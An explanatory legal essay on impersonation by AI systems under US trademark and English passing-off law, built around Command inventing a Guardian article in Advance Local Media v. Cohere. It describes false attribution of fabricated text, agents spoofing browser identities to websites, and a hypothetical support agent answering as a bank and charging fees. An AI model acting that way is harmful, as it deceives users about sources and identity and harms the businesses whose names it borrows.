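# Legal tests for when an AI agent impersonates a trusted entity

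## What does it mean for an AI system to impersonate a trusted entity?

An AI system impersonates a trusted entity when its conduct misleads someone into believing that they are dealing with that entity, or with something the entity made, runs or approved. The entity can be a business, a public body, a profession or a single person, and it is trusted if people rely on what comes in its name. Courts dealt with impersonation by humans long before computers, mostly in disputes between traders. American judges ask whether buyers are likely to mistake where goods or services come from. English judges apply the tort of passing off, which makes a trader liable for misrepresenting goods or services as another trader's and damaging that trader as a result. Impersonation now also occurs through generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, and lawyers disagree about how well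 the old tests fit these new cases.

A lawsuit that fourteen news and magazine publishers filed in New York in February 2025 contains a clear example of an AI system impersonating a trusted entity. Someone on the publishers' side asked Command, a language model made by the Canadian company Cohere, for a Guardian article by its headline. The article, published on 7 October 2024, was about survivors of the massacre at the Nova music festival in Israel who had returned to the site a year later. According to Advance Local Media's *Complaint* (2025), Command instead produced a piece about a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia, Canada, labelled "published on June 29 2022 in The Guardian by Luke Harding". The piece quoted a retired teacher, Tom Bagley, on how it felt to return to the scene, although the gunman had murdered him. It also included the line "The Guardian has spoken to many of those caught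 up in the tragedy." The Guardian never ran any such article.

The cause was that retrieval-augmented generation, a feature of Cohere's chat service that fetches web pages and builds the answer from them, was turned off. With it on, Command often returned something very close to the real article. Without it, the model had only the patterns it had learned in training, and it filled the request with a plausible headline, byline, date and quotations. Engineers call such inventions hallucinations. This kind is hallucinated attribution, which is invented content under a real source's name, and the publishers say that nothing on the screen warned the user of it.

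The example comes from one side of a dispute. According to iNFOnews' *Cohere asks U.S. court to toss complaint from media alleging copyright infringement*, Cohere accused the publishers of using its software to "manufacture a case" and said that they must have "stylized" their prompts to draw out their own material. That objection has some force against the examples of copying, but less against a request that consisted of a newspaper's name and a headline. Judge Colleen McMahon let the case go forward in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

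The article's factual errors have little bearing on whether it was an impersonation. Even if the model had got every detail of the Nova anniversary right, the article would still have carried the name of a newspaper that did not write it.

### Five situations

People use the word "impersonation" for several things AI systems do, which differ in what conveys the false claim and whom it deceives.

In the Guardian example, Command falsely labelled its output as coming from The Guardian. It did not pretend to be The Guardian, and the user knew that a chatbot was answering. Lawyers call such a label a mark, meaning a name, logo or other sign that shows the public where goods or services come from. Pictures can carry marks too. In Getty Images v Stability AI, an English court had to decide how to treat an image generator that reproduced a photo agency's watermark.

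The analysis is different when the software makes the claim about itself. An AI agent is a system that takes actions for someone, such as writing to people, browsing or buying, rather than only answering questions. Suppose an agent telephones a customer and says "this is your bank". The statement is true if the bank runs the agent but is impersonation if a fraudster does, even if the words and voice are the same, so the wording alone cannot settle the matter. A chatbot might also introduce itself as a registered nurse. That claim can be difficult to challenge under a body of law that owners of names enforce, because no single business owns the word "nurse".

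An AI system that uses a cloned voice or face can claim to be someone without saying so, because the resemblance implies it. *Is This Real?*, an overview that the law firm Wiley Rein published in September 2026, warns companies that their own digital avatars and voice agents may copy a real person without permission, and that outsiders may use AI to pose as the company, its executives or its staff. An outsider who clones an executive's voice impersonates both the executive and the company the executive appears to speak for.

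An AI system that copies a trusted website is only indirectly involved in the impersonation. For example, someone asks a coding tool to reproduce a bank's login page, then puts the copy online at a similar address. Visitors who type in their passwords never interact with the AI system, which made the page that the person uses to impersonate the bank.

Finally, an agent may hide what it is from another computer. A program that requests a web page normally sends a short line of text identifying itself, for example as the Chrome browser or a search engine's crawler. The program writes that line itself, so an agent can send the one an ordinary browser would send, and the website may then treat it as a human visitor. This can happen without any person forming a belief at the time. This kind of disguise is easy to confuse with simple disobedience. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell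 automated visitors, by name, which pages to leave alone. Advance Local Media and its fellow publishers allege that several of them used the file to exclude Cohere's crawlers and that Cohere copied their articles anyway. Ignoring the file disobeys a request, but a crawler impersonates something only if it uses another name to get in.

### Three mistakes

The recipient can be wrong about who is speaking, who approved what is said, and whether the speaker is human. These mistakes often occur together, as when an employee takes a video call from a fake finance director, but each can occur alone.

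Readers can be misled about whether a publisher approved an AI system's output even when they are right about who wrote the text. In October 2024, Business Insider published an article on its website at 11:08 a.m. about Disney's search for a chief executive. The publishers allege that by 1:14 p.m. Command was supplying nearly the whole text on request, including the notice "This story is available exclusively to Business Insider subscribers." A reader would have been right to think Business Insider wrote the article but wrong to assume it had agreed to the arrangement. That assumption is natural because many of these publishers do license their articles to AI companies. McMahon thought that their public announcements of those deals made readers more likely to mistake Command's inventions for real articles.

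When a company's own customer-service agent has a first name and a chatty manner, a customer may mistake it for a person, but is right to believe that it speaks for the company with its approval. Conversely, a chatbot can be open about being a machine while falsely claiming that a particular hospital runs it.

Trademark law addresses mistakes about who is speaking and who approved the message. It offers little help to someone who only mistook a machine for a human, because software that doesn't pose as a particular person or organization doesn't use anyone's reputation. Some newer statutes instead ban certain false claims of identity, regardless of how many people believe them.

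### What a mark does

Few readers can check a newspaper's report from a war zone, so they rely on the newspaper's name, which they have learned to associate with a certain standard of work. They can rely on it because one organisation is responsible for everything published under that name and suffers if the standard drops. The names of medicines, banks and biscuits work the same way.

Confusion about source is a mistake about who made or supplied something, while confusion about sponsorship is a mistake about who licensed, paid for or endorsed it. McMahon summarised the publishers' case as one in which users wrongly believe that invented articles "are written by, associated with, or approved by" the publishers. "Written by" concerns source, and the other two concern sponsorship. False endorsement is the legal term for falsely suggesting that a person or business supports something or has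 ties to it.

A chatbot may use a trusted entity's name accurately. It may say that The Guardian reported something if The Guardian did, just as a dealer in second-hand handbags may say that a bag is a Chanel if Chanel made it. Cohere argued that it used the publishers' names in this way, to identify the article the user had asked for. The publishers replied that by this logic any company could put Chanel's name on bags that Chanel did not make. McMahon agreed with them but did not make a final ruling on the defence.

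Trademark protection serves both buyers and sellers. Buyers get what they thought they were getting, which with news may affect how they vote or what they do about an illness. Sellers keep the customers their reputation earned and avoid blame for work they did not do. The publishers complain of both lost customers and undeserved blame, because readers who accept the chatbot's version have less reason to visit the paper's site or subscribe, and those who notice how bad the article is may think less of the paper.

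The two interests do not carry equal weight in court, however. Under the Lanham Act, the US federal trademark statute, the business can sue but the deceived customer cannot. This usually works well enough, because a reader misled by one fake article has lost little and is unlikely to hire a lawyer, while the newspaper has the money and motive to sue. But it leaves a gap when the trusted entity is a profession. The patient who believed the chatbot was a nurse has been wronged at least as badly as the reader, but there is no business that can sue as The Guardian could.

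### Developer, operator and user

An AI output usually involves three parties. The developer builds the system, the operator offers it to the public, and the user prompts it. One firm can be both developer and operator. Cohere, for example, built Command and runs a chat service where anyone can try it. But Cohere's customers can also negotiate agreements to run the model on their own computers. If a bank did so and offered the model to its customers, the bank would be the operator and Cohere would be only the developer.

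The developer decides what goes into training and which filters to build, and the publishers allege that Cohere could have prevented the false attributions and chose not to. An operator typically decides what the assistant is called and which functions to switch on. The user decides what to ask for. Users of Cohere's chat service could also turn retrieval off, which could change the output from a near-copy of a real article to a fabricated one. The publishers point out that users may not have understood what turning it off would do.

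The user can also be either the victim or the deceiver. A user who asks for a Guardian article and gets a fake is deceived, while one who asks for a replica of a bank's website is usually trying to deceive someone outside the conversation. A rule written for one of these users will fit the other badly.

### How sure a court must be

Disputes about marks are mostly civil cases, in which English courts decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities. The side that has the burden of proof must persuade the court that its version is more likely true than not. American lawyers call this standard preponderance of the evidence. It is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for criminal convictions.

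In an American court, a complaint can survive an early motion to dismiss if it sets out a plausible claim, and the judge assumes that the facts it alleges are true. McMahon was ruling at that stage, so her decision allows the publishers to try to prove their allegations about Command but does not find any of them true. Proving them will take some work because chats are private, and outsiders rarely see what a system produced for other users. For the same reason, she let the claims proceed on outputs that the publishers' own investigators had obtained.

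The central question in trademark law is whether confusion is likely, and the balance of probabilities is how sure the court must be of the answer. A judge can therefore find for The Guardian if she thinks it slightly more probable than not that a substantial minority of readers would take the invented article for The Guardian's, even if most readers would not. American courts use the less precise phrase "appreciable number" of buyers.

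### A quarrel over a name

Some trademark suits against AI companies are not about impersonation. In October 2026 the California software company TradeSun sued OpenAI over the name of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. TradeSun has sold software under the name Astra since 2021 and registered it as a federal trademark in 2022, according to 杨 in *OpenAI遭商标侵权诉讼，"Astra"名称引发法律纠纷*, a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg's coverage. Both companies sell to banks and other financial firms, for tasks such as extracting data from documents and screening for risk. TradeSun's theory is reverse confusion, in which a large newcomer uses a smaller firm's mark so widely that customers mistake the smaller firm's product for the newcomer's. Law360's *OpenAI's 'Astra' Name Causes 'Reverse Confusion,' Co. Says* reports that this may even make the earlier user look like the copycat. OpenAI says the suit has no basis.

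This dispute is over the name GPT-6 Astra, so the model's output has no bearing on it. People at OpenAI chose the name, it stays the same from one conversation to the next, and a court can compare it with TradeSun's. The model doesn't pose as TradeSun. If TradeSun is right, its customers wrongly think of OpenAI when they see a product that has been called Astra for five years, even though TradeSun hasn't posed as anyone. In the Cohere case, no one has shown so far that an employee decided to put The Guardian's name on a story about Nova Scotia, though the publishers allege that the company knew its model did such things. The software generated the label for one user in one conversation, and the next request might have produced a different article under a different byline.

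A single product can give rise to both sorts of complaint. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued By Cameo Over Claims Sora Infringes on Trademarks* (2025) described a suit by the company behind Cameo, a service that sells personalised videos from real celebrities. OpenAI had used the name "Cameo" for a tool in Sora, its video generator, that made videos with celebrities' digital likenesses. The suit challenged the name, and in February 2026, as 杨 notes, a federal judge barred OpenAI from using it. A celebrity who appeared in one of those videos without consent would have a complaint about the video itself, which renaming the tool would not resolve.

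## How do US courts decide whether people are likely to be confused?

Most American trademark suits rest on two sections of the Lanham Act. Section 32 lets the owner of a registered mark sue anyone who uses a copy or imitation of it in a way likely to confuse buyers. Section 43(a)(1)(A) does not require registration and covers any name, symbol or false designation of origin that is likely to mislead people about a business's ties to someone else, or about who made, sponsored or approved what it sells. Performers rely on it when a company imitates their voice or face. Publishers are using both sections to sue Cohere, whose model Command put The Guardian's name on an article it had invented.

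Either one requires an owner to show that it has a valid mark, that the defendant used the mark in commerce without consent, and that the use is likely to confuse consumers about the origin or sponsorship of the defendant's goods. Cohere did not dispute that the publishers owned valid marks, but it disputed the rest. The parties also disagreed about what Cohere's goods are. Cohere could be described as selling articles, since customers who ask for an article receive one, or as selling access to software that produces text. Much of the case depends on which description a court accepts.

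### The eight Polaroid factors

Judges in New York assess likely confusion using eight factors that the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, set out in 1961. Polaroid, the camera company, had sued Polarad, which made microwave and television equipment. The names were close but the products were not, so the judges needed a way to estimate whether a buyer would connect them. Without simply adding up the factors, judges use them to decide whether consumers who look at the product as a whole are likely to be mistaken. A court can apply all eight to a chatbot's output, though some fit awkwardly.

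The strength of the plaintiff's mark is how firmly the public associates it with one source. Advance Local Media and the other publishers allege that decades of exclusive use have made their titles strong. This factor will usually favour the plaintiff in an impersonation case, because a fraudster has little reason to use a name that people don't already trust.

In most disputes, the lawyers argue hardest about how similar the marks are in appearance, sound and meaning. If a chatbot writes "The Guardian", the names are identical and similarity isn't in dispute. But if an AI agent doesn't use a name at all, a judge has no mark to compare. This could happen when someone asks for a column in the style of a particular newspaper and circulates it as genuine, or when a telephone agent says only "this is your bank".

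Proximity is how close the two parties' products are in the market, and it depends heavily on how Cohere's goods are described. An invented news article competes directly with a real one, but software for translating a company's documents doesn't compete with a newspaper. Judges also consider how likely the plaintiff is to "bridge the gap" by entering the defendant's market. Some publishers have already started to do so by licensing their articles to AI companies, and those suing Cohere say its conduct hinders them from developing their own licensed chatbots.

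Actual confusion means evidence that real people have made the mistake, such as customers who complained to the wrong company. It helps a plaintiff but isn't essential, and the Second Circuit has said that its absence doesn't necessarily prove anything, because such evidence is expensive and hard to find. It is even harder to find with chatbots. The buyer of a fake handbag may discover the truth when Chanel refuses to repair it, but someone who reads a fabricated newspaper article in a private chat may never learn that it's fake, and the newspaper may never hear from them.

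Under the good faith factor, a judge asks whether the person who chose a name knew of the older mark and hoped to profit from its reputation. Software generated the label on the invented Guardian article, so the judge has to ask instead what the company knew about its model. The publishers allege that Cohere has admitted knowing that Command hallucinates. But knowing that a system makes errors is not the same as wanting to profit from a newspaper's reputation, so a judge could reasonably treat the factor as neutral.

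The quality of the defendant's product can help either side. A poor product damages the trademark owner's reputation, while a good one is harder to tell from the original. The publishers call Command's fabrications badly written and often inaccurate, which helps them show harm but also lets Cohere argue that a regular reader would spot the fakes. As models write better, bad prose will do less harm to newspapers' reputations, and readers will find the fakes harder to detect.

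The last factor is the sophistication of the buyers. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which presumably choose software with care, but that care doesn't help anyone recognise a fake article. A court could also consider that many people now know chatbots make things up. A defendant might argue that a sensible user discounts any attribution from a model that isn't searching the web, but that argument is weaker when the invented article has a headline, a date and a reporter's name.

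California is in the Ninth Circuit, whose judges use a list of factors from a 1979 dispute between two boat brands, Slickcraft and Sleekcraft. The Sleekcraft list shares seven factors with Polaroid's, but replaces the quality of the defendant's product with whether the two parties sell through the same marketing channels. In 2011, in a case about a company that bought a rival's name as a search keyword, the Ninth Circuit warned judges against applying the list rigidly online and told them to consider also how the advertisement was labelled and what surrounded it on the screen. The same approach would suit chatbots, because a notice above the text saying that the article is invented could prevent the confusion.

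In *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement* (2006), the trademark scholar Barton Beebe examined 331 federal district court opinions from 2000 to 2004. He found that a few of the eight factors decided most cases and that judges tended to bring the others into line with the result. Similarity of the marks mattered most, and plaintiffs who failed on it almost never won. When judges found that the defendant had acted in bad faith, they nearly always found likely confusion too.

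Most of these opinions concerned businesses with similar names, so the degree of similarity helped judges assess confusion. It is much less helpful with chatbots. Command would print "The Guardian" identically in an accurate citation and in a fabrication, but only the fabrication misleads anyone about who wrote the text. A judge would have to look at what the surrounding text attributes to the newspaper.

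### Advance Local Media v. Cohere

Judge Colleen McMahon ruled on Cohere's motion to dismiss on 13 November 2025, before the parties had finished gathering evidence. She had to take the publishers' allegations as true, so her decision concerns how the law would apply if they proved them.

That account includes another invention besides the Guardian article. When asked for an article from a Texas newspaper, Command replied "Here is the article from the Fort Worth Star-Telegram" and made up the details.

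Cohere argued that this was not use of a mark in commerce. Under the Lanham Act, a seller normally uses a mark for goods by putting it on them or their packaging, and for services by displaying it when selling or advertising them. Cohere said its customers buy access to the model, not particular outputs. Each output is a one-off answer that only the person who asked for it sees, which is rather different from a label on a product.

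McMahon applied a looser test from an earlier Second Circuit decision, under which consumers must have seen the mark in connection with a commercial transaction. On the publishers' account they did, because the newspapers' names appeared in a free trial of Cohere's chat service, which was effectively an advertisement to win paying customers. She also accepted that the false labels could divert readers and subscriptions from the publishers. Cohere relied on a 2005 case about WhenU, whose software opened pop-up advertisements when people visited certain websites, including the site of the lens seller 1-800 Contacts. WhenU won because it never displayed 1-800's marks, but Command shows users the newspapers' names.

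This reasoning depends heavily on the free trial. If a false label appeared when a company ran Command on its own computers for its own staff, nobody would be trying out a product. McMahon did not accept that such private deployments put Cohere outside the Act's reach, but she postponed deciding how extensively Cohere had used the marks until the parties had exchanged evidence. The argument about diverted readers could still apply inside a company, because an employee who accepts a fake article has less need of the real one.

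Cohere also objected that the publishers had not addressed the Polaroid factors. McMahon held that they didn't have to. The factors are mainly for comparing marks that are similar but distinct, and courts can skip them when the defendant uses an identical mark. Cohere did not deny that the names in Command's outputs were indistinguishable from the registered ones.

Courts have used this shortcut in cases about counterfeits, where the label is almost the only thing that misleads people. Applying it whenever a chatbot's answer names a newspaper would be a serious mistake, because accurate citations contain identical names too. McMahon did not rely on the shortcut alone. She also found confusion plausible on the facts alleged, because readers associate these titles with reliable reporting, Command's articles compete with the publishers' own, and nothing makes it readily apparent to users that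 the text is wrong.

The publishers did not have to identify any reader whom Command had fooled. Cohere cited two decisions that require an "appreciable number" of consumers to be at risk of confusion, which lawyers usually try to show with surveys. But the judges in those cases ruled after discovery, when each side must give the other its relevant documents and answer questions. The publishers had not yet had the chance to gather evidence that way.

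Cohere's remaining defence was nominative fair use. It argued that Command named newspapers only to identify what the customer had requested. The doctrine protects someone who needs a brand's name to describe the brand's own product and does not falsely imply that the brand's owner is an affiliate or has endorsed anything. Using the Fort Worth example, the publishers argued that Command would have used the Star-Telegram's name fairly if it had answered that it did not have access to the newspaper's article. Instead, Command said "here is the article" and supplied its own text, so the name did not refer to anything the Star-Telegram had made.

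McMahon sided with the publishers, but she wrote only that she was "doubtful" that the doctrine applies and would not decide the merits on a motion to dismiss, so Cohere can raise the defence again. Lawyers sometimes describe this part of her decision as more final than it is. Thompson Coburn's *Cited and Indicted*, a law firm's summary, reports that the court found the doctrine does not apply, and McMahon's own heading is worded to similar effect.

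She also rejected Cohere's broader argument that trademark law should not apply to "communicative products" such as a chatbot's answers. Cohere relied on Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox (2003), in which the Supreme Court refused to let Fox use the Lanham Act against a company that had copied a television series and sold it as its own work, a practice called reverse passing off. The publishers alleged ordinary passing off, and McMahon found that Dastar did not bar that claim.

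### The plaintiffs' own prompts

Cohere's best objection was that the examples in the complaint came from the publishers' investigators rather than real users, and McMahon mostly postponed answering it. Cohere's motion, quoted in BetaKit's *Outcome of copyright case against Cohere uncertain but likely "precedent-setting"*, said the complaint offered "a deafening nothing about real-world users". According to MLex's *Cohere moves to dismiss news publishers' US infringement claims* (2025), Cohere said its actual customers use its software at work to search their own data, translate documents, monitor compliance or manage projects. Cohere also denied that the tool the publishers tested was one of its products, calling it a "developer-focused demo environment" in a blog post quoted in The Canadian Press' *Cohere asks US court to toss complaint from media alleging copyright infringement*. It told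 the court that the investigators had broken its terms of service to get these outputs, and that no genuine user would do so.

Courts must predict whether ordinary people are likely to be confused, and an investigator who asks for a fake article in order to sue over it is not confused by it. With enough attempts, a person can get a language model to produce almost anything, so an output that someone went looking for shows what the model can do, but not how often it does it or whether anyone else will see the result.

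The publishers replied that their prompts were the sort any reader might type, which is true of the Guardian prompt. They also pointed out that Cohere marketed Command as a way to keep up with the news, including through an online demonstration with a ready-made request to summarise recent technology stories. The marketing supports their copyright claims better than their trademark claims, because at least some of it was about searching the web, and Command invented the articles when web search was off. Someone who wanted the latest news would have little reason to turn web search off, although the publishers say that some users don't understand the setting.

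The publishers also argue that a company infringes even if it rarely puts a false label on its goods. A court may accept that argument for a seller of counterfeit watches, who knows what each customer is getting, but it is harder to accept for software whose makers cannot foresee each answer. Who should be liable for those answers is a separate dispute.

Cohere had cited Matthew Bender v. West Publishing (1998) to counter the investigators' examples. In that copyright case about discs of court judgments, the only person West could identify as having misused the discs was its own lawyer. Judge McMahon found that case different because the court had ruled after discovery, but the Cohere case is now reaching the same stage. If Cohere has kept adequate records of its free trial, they may show whether real users asked for articles with web search off and what they received. If hardly any did,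 Cohere can repeat its objection to the investigators' examples, this time with evidence.

The parties have spent 2026 preparing for that argument. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports in its running record of the case, *Advanced Local Media v. Cohere*, that Cohere has answered the complaint and that Ona Wang, the magistrate judge assigned to the main group of copyright suits against OpenAI, has taken over discovery. A magistrate judge has ordered the publishers to hand over their newsroom AI policies, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*. According to the blog's *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (2026), the parties have until 18 December 2026 to file motions for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide without a trial because the evidence leaves no real factual dispute.

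### Dilution

Section 43(c) of the Lanham Act lets the owner of a very famous mark sue for dilution without showing that anyone is likely to be confused or that the two businesses compete. Dilution takes two forms. Blurring weakens the link between a mark and its owner. If someone sold Kodak pianos, buyers might not think the camera company made them, but the word would no longer bring only one company to mind. Tarnishment harms the mark's reputation by associating it with something shoddy or unsavoury. The owner has to show that the mark is famous, that the defendant began using it in commerce after it became famous, and that the use is likely to blur or tarnish it.

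A dilution claim fits some hallucinated attributions better than a confusion claim does. Suppose that everyone who asks a chatbot for Mashable articles knows that it may invent them. Few of these readers will be confused about the source, but after enough bad articles they may still think less of Mashable. Cohere's argument that sensible users distrust its model's attributions would therefore be weaker against a dilution claim.

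Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable, CNET, IGN and more than 40 other titles, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's answers sometimes attribute material to its publications inaccurately or misleadingly. Two of its nine claims were for trademark dilution, one under federal law and one under Delaware law, and none was for infringement by confusion. The publishers suing Cohere pleaded confusion but not dilution. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Ziff Davis's federal dilution claim, arguing that its marks were not famous.

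A mark is famous under the Act only if the general consuming public of the United States widely recognises it as a sign of where the owner's goods or services come from, so being well known among technology enthusiasts isn't enough. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, found that Ziff Davis had alleged enough to show fame for only one of its seven marks, MASHABLE. The website dated from 2005, Time magazine had named it among the 25 best blogs in the world by 2009, and it had an average of 12.9 million visitors a month and 22.7 million followers on social media.

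Some of the marks that failed belonged to publications with larger audiences than Mashable. The other six websites averaged between 3.2 million and 23.9 million visitors a month, and one had 53.5 million followers. The outcomes differed because of how Ziff Davis drafted its complaint. The company stated that Mashable's success happened "under the MASHABLE Mark", but it described the other publications as popular without connecting their popularity to their marks. It also gave revenue for whole categories of websites and did not say how much it had spent promoting each mark. Stein reasoned that dilution law protects marks, not brands in general. The distinction seems slight when the website and the mark share a name, and better drafting might have saved more of the claims.

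The ruling settles little about chatbots because Stein considered only whether the marks were famous, again taking the allegations as true. He did not decide whether a false attribution by ChatGPT blurs or tarnishes a mark. In an April 2025 ruling in the New York Times litigation, he had also found that newspapers had adequately alleged that their marks were famous, citing the papers' long histories, national circulation, millions of readers and many awards. A regional newspaper would struggle to meet that standard.

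Encyclopaedia Britannica has also sued OpenAI, partly over text that ChatGPT invented and falsely attributed to Britannica. In the litigation over OpenAI's use of news articles, the main contest in late 2026 is about copyright. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a summary judgment ruling on whether OpenAI's copying was fair use. The briefs discuss "market dilution", the copyright argument that a flood of AI-generated writing will reduce demand for the originals. This argument is unrelated to the dilution of famous marks. A fair use win for OpenAI would not end the MASHABLE claim, because a right to copy a publisher's articles does not include a right to put the publisher's name on different ones.

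## What must be shown for passing off?

English judges mostly apply three elements that Lord Oliver set out in 1990 in Reckitt & Colman v Borden, known as the Jif Lemon case, rather than weighing a list of factors like Polaroid's. The claimant must prove that its goods or services have goodwill with the public. It must also prove that the defendant made a misrepresentation likely to lead people to believe that the defendant's goods or services are the claimant's, and that this false belief has damaged the claimant or probably will.

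Reckitt's predecessors began selling lemon juice in 1956 under the name Jif, in yellow plastic squeeze packs shaped like lemons. For almost thirty years hardly anyone else in Britain sold juice that way. Borden, an American food company, had sold bottled juice there since 1975 under the name ReaLemon, and in the mid-1980s it decided to sell plastic lemons too. According to Casemine's *Reckitt and Colman Products Ltd v. Borden Inc & Ors*, an online case summary, Reckitt sued before any of Borden's three designs went on public sale. English courts allow such a claim, called quia timet ("because he fears"), against a wrong that has not happened yet. After a trial, Mr Justice Walton barred all three designs, and the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords upheld the ban.

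### Goodwill

Goodwill is the attraction that brings customers to a business, and it attaches to whatever sign they recognise the goods by. For Reckitt that sign was the lemon-shaped pack, which shoppers took to be Jif. They didn't need to have heard of Reckitt, as long as they associated the pack with a single source. According to CIPIL, Cambridge University's centre for intellectual property law, the tort has been based on goodwill rather than ownership of the mark since the House of Lords decided a case for the sports-goods firm Spalding in 1915. A name that has never attracted customers therefore gets no protection, however distinctive it is.

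A claimant needs very little goodwill to show passing off. In *Lumos Skincare Ltd v Sweet Squared Ltd & Ors* (Court of Appeal, 2013), the claimant sold four anti-ageing products, and its sales had only just reached £10,000 a quarter when another firm launched nail products under the same name. Lord Justice Lloyd thought that was enough, and mentioned an older claim in which the whole business was one fish and chip van on the Isle of Wight.

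A public body can have goodwill too. A company called Intellectual Property Agency sent owners of patents and trade marks official-looking letters reminding them to renew. It charged at least £1,280 to renew a trade mark, while the UK Intellectual Property Office charged £200. According to a law firm's note on the case, Simmons & Simmons' *Passing off may be more useful than you think* (2016), the court held that the Office had goodwill among the people who use its services, even though it is a government department with no competitors. A tax authority or a health service could presumably make the same argument against a chatbot that answered in its name.

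### Misrepresentation

Borden's plastic lemons had labels with its own brand on them, and it argued that a careful shopper who read one would know whose juice it was. Walton found that shoppers paid the labels little attention and bought the lemons assuming they were Jif or a new kind of Jif. The House of Lords held that Borden could not rely on their carelessness. According to the case digest *Reckitt and Coleman Properties Ltd v Borden Inc*, it is no defence that people would have avoided the mistake by being "more literate, careful, perspicacious, wary or prudent".

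This indulgence has a limit, which Teoh's *Morons in a Hurry, Buying Lemons in a Jiffy* traces to two disputes from 1979. Mr Justice Foster rejected a claim by the owners of the Morning Star newspaper because only "a moron in a hurry" would confuse the two papers. Lord Denning then turned the remark into a rule that the claimant must show confusion among ordinary, sensible members of the public, not just a small, unobservant section of it. The rule is compatible with the Jif decision because ordinary, sensible people buy lemon juice without reading the label.

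Cohere's argument that sensible users discount what a chatbot attributes to a newspaper would therefore be treated differently in England, where a judge would ask whether users actually discount it. If most of them believe the byline, it would not help Cohere that they ought to know better.

Confusion alone is not enough. English judges distinguish a customer who thinks "I wonder if there is a connection" from one who thinks "I assume there is a connection", and only the assumption counts. The line can be hard to draw. In the Lumos case, someone at a spa that bought the skincare products saw an advertisement for the nail products and emailed the company to ask whether this was "a different branch of the company". The trial judge was inclined to think she was only wondering, but Lloyd, on appeal, thought she had plainly assumed a connection. The customer need not believe that the claimant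 made the goods. A false belief that the claimant approves of them or does business with the seller can be enough, and judges have extended this to false endorsement by celebrities.

The defendant need not have meant to deceive anyone. Walton found that Borden had intended to pass off its juice as Reckitt's, and Reckitt still won after the Court of Appeal reversed that finding. But intent is useful evidence, because a court will more readily find that a defendant who set out to deceive succeeded, according to *Parker-Knoll v Knoll International*, a digest of a 1962 House of Lords decision on two furniture makers.

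This makes passing off easier to apply to software than some neighbouring torts. In 2024 Domestic & General, which sells protection plans for household appliances, won a claim for causing loss by unlawful means, rather than passing off, against a group of firms whose cold callers implied that they were the customer's existing provider. As Sprintlaw's *Domestic & General Group Limited & Ors v Premier Protect Holdings Limited* explains, the court had to consider whether the callers spoke knowingly or recklessly and whether the firms intended to take the claimant's customers. A company whose AI agent has drifted into posing as someone else may have had no such intention, but it could still be liable for passing off.

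### A substantial number

Lord Oliver asked whether, on the balance of probabilities, "a substantial number" of the public would buy Borden's juice believing it to be Jif. That number can be less than a majority. In a later case between the skincare brand Neutrogena and a rival called Neutralia, Mr Justice Jacob said there can be passing off even if most people are not fooled most of the time. Enough of the claimant's customers or potential customers must be deceived to have a real effect on its trade or goodwill. Neutrogena won even though it had only about 0.25% of the British shampoo market.

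In the Lumos judgment, Lloyd explained that the number of people deceived is measured against the claimant's own public, not the whole country, so a small business needs only a small number. He also rejected the trial judge's complaint that Lumos had not produced a single deceived buyer. The people most likely to be deceived were salon customers whom the company had never met, and a customer who discovered the mistake might have no reason to tell anyone. A judge can infer deception from the circumstances, but if the judge thinks the case is borderline, the claim will fail unless evidence of actual deception is enough to decide it.

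All of this suits private chats, where the newspaper or the bank rarely meets the person misled. But the relative standard is awkward for very large claimants. If a thousand of a bank's two million customers take someone else's chatbot for the bank's, they are a tiny fraction of its customers, yet they may have handed over their account details. A court would probably ask what proportion of the customers who came across the chatbot were deceived, since Lloyd's analysis depended on what customers would think on seeing the nail products. The effect on the bank's goodwill would be a separate matter, and it could be serious even if few customers were deceived.

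### Damage

In the Jif case the damage was lost sales. Walton found that millions of them would go to Borden, according to Casemine. The Intellectual Property Office lost no money, because the imitator generally did pay the renewal fees, but the judge held that harm to the Office's standing among its users was sufficient. The company and its director were liable for £500,000, the most that court could award. A newspaper could claim for lost sales or for harm to its reputation when a chatbot invents an article in its name.

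### A support agent that answers as the bank

Suppose a company runs a website that offers help with bank cards. A customer of the fictional Aldermoor Bank finds it through a search engine and tells its AI agent that her Aldermoor card has stopped working. The agent replies, "Sorry about that. Let's get your card working again." It asks for her address and date of birth, tells her that the account looks fine, and charges her £20 for priority service. The company has no connection to the bank, and the agent has never claimed otherwise.

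Aldermoor would prove goodwill from its customers and years of trading. Damage would not be difficult to prove either. The bank may not sell card support, so it may have lost no sales, but customers who paid £20 for nothing will blame it, as the Office's users might have done. The parties would dispute misrepresentation, on which there is a close precedent.

In 2006 the broadcaster Sky sued firms that telephoned its subscribers to sell extended warranties on satellite equipment. According to CMS's *BSkyB Wins Passing Off Action Against Telesales Companies* (2007), the judge found that the firms' names, letters, sales scripts and suggestion that callers could see the customer's Sky account together amounted to passing off. A seller could also be liable if it realised that a customer took it for Sky and did not correct the mistake. The court found no passing off in the oral marketing, however,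 according to 8 New Square's *British Sky Broadcasting Plc and Others v. Sky Home Services Limited* (2008), a summary from the chambers of one of Sky's barristers. But when Sky sued another warranty seller in 2011, the judge cited the 2006 decision for the point that a caller's failure to correct a customer's mistake was sufficient for passing off.

If Aldermoor's imitator never says who it is, the bank should win. The agent speaks as though it can see the account and repair the card, which ordinarily only the bank can do, so the customer has good reason to assume she is talking to the bank. The bank would not have to rely on silence alone, which helps because it is hard to say when software "realises" that a customer is mistaken. A customer who writes "why did you block my card?" makes her mistake clear in the transcript, but perhaps no human at the company read it. A site that gave only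 general advice about cards, under its own prominent brand, would be much safer, because its users might wonder about a connection with the bank without assuming one.

If the agent says "independent service" only when someone asks, the bank should still win, because the disclosure doesn't reach customers who trust the agent and so never ask. In Sky's 2011 case, a seller evaded the question even when asked. *Sky victorious in battle against Sky box warranty vendors* (Ramanathan, 2011) reports that one customer asked "How do I know you're from Sky?" and the seller answered "you will get all your confirmation, everything you need to know". The firm had given its real identity in the small print of its literature, but the court thought that some customers would miss it and that those who noticed it would conclude that the firm was part of Sky or authorised by it.

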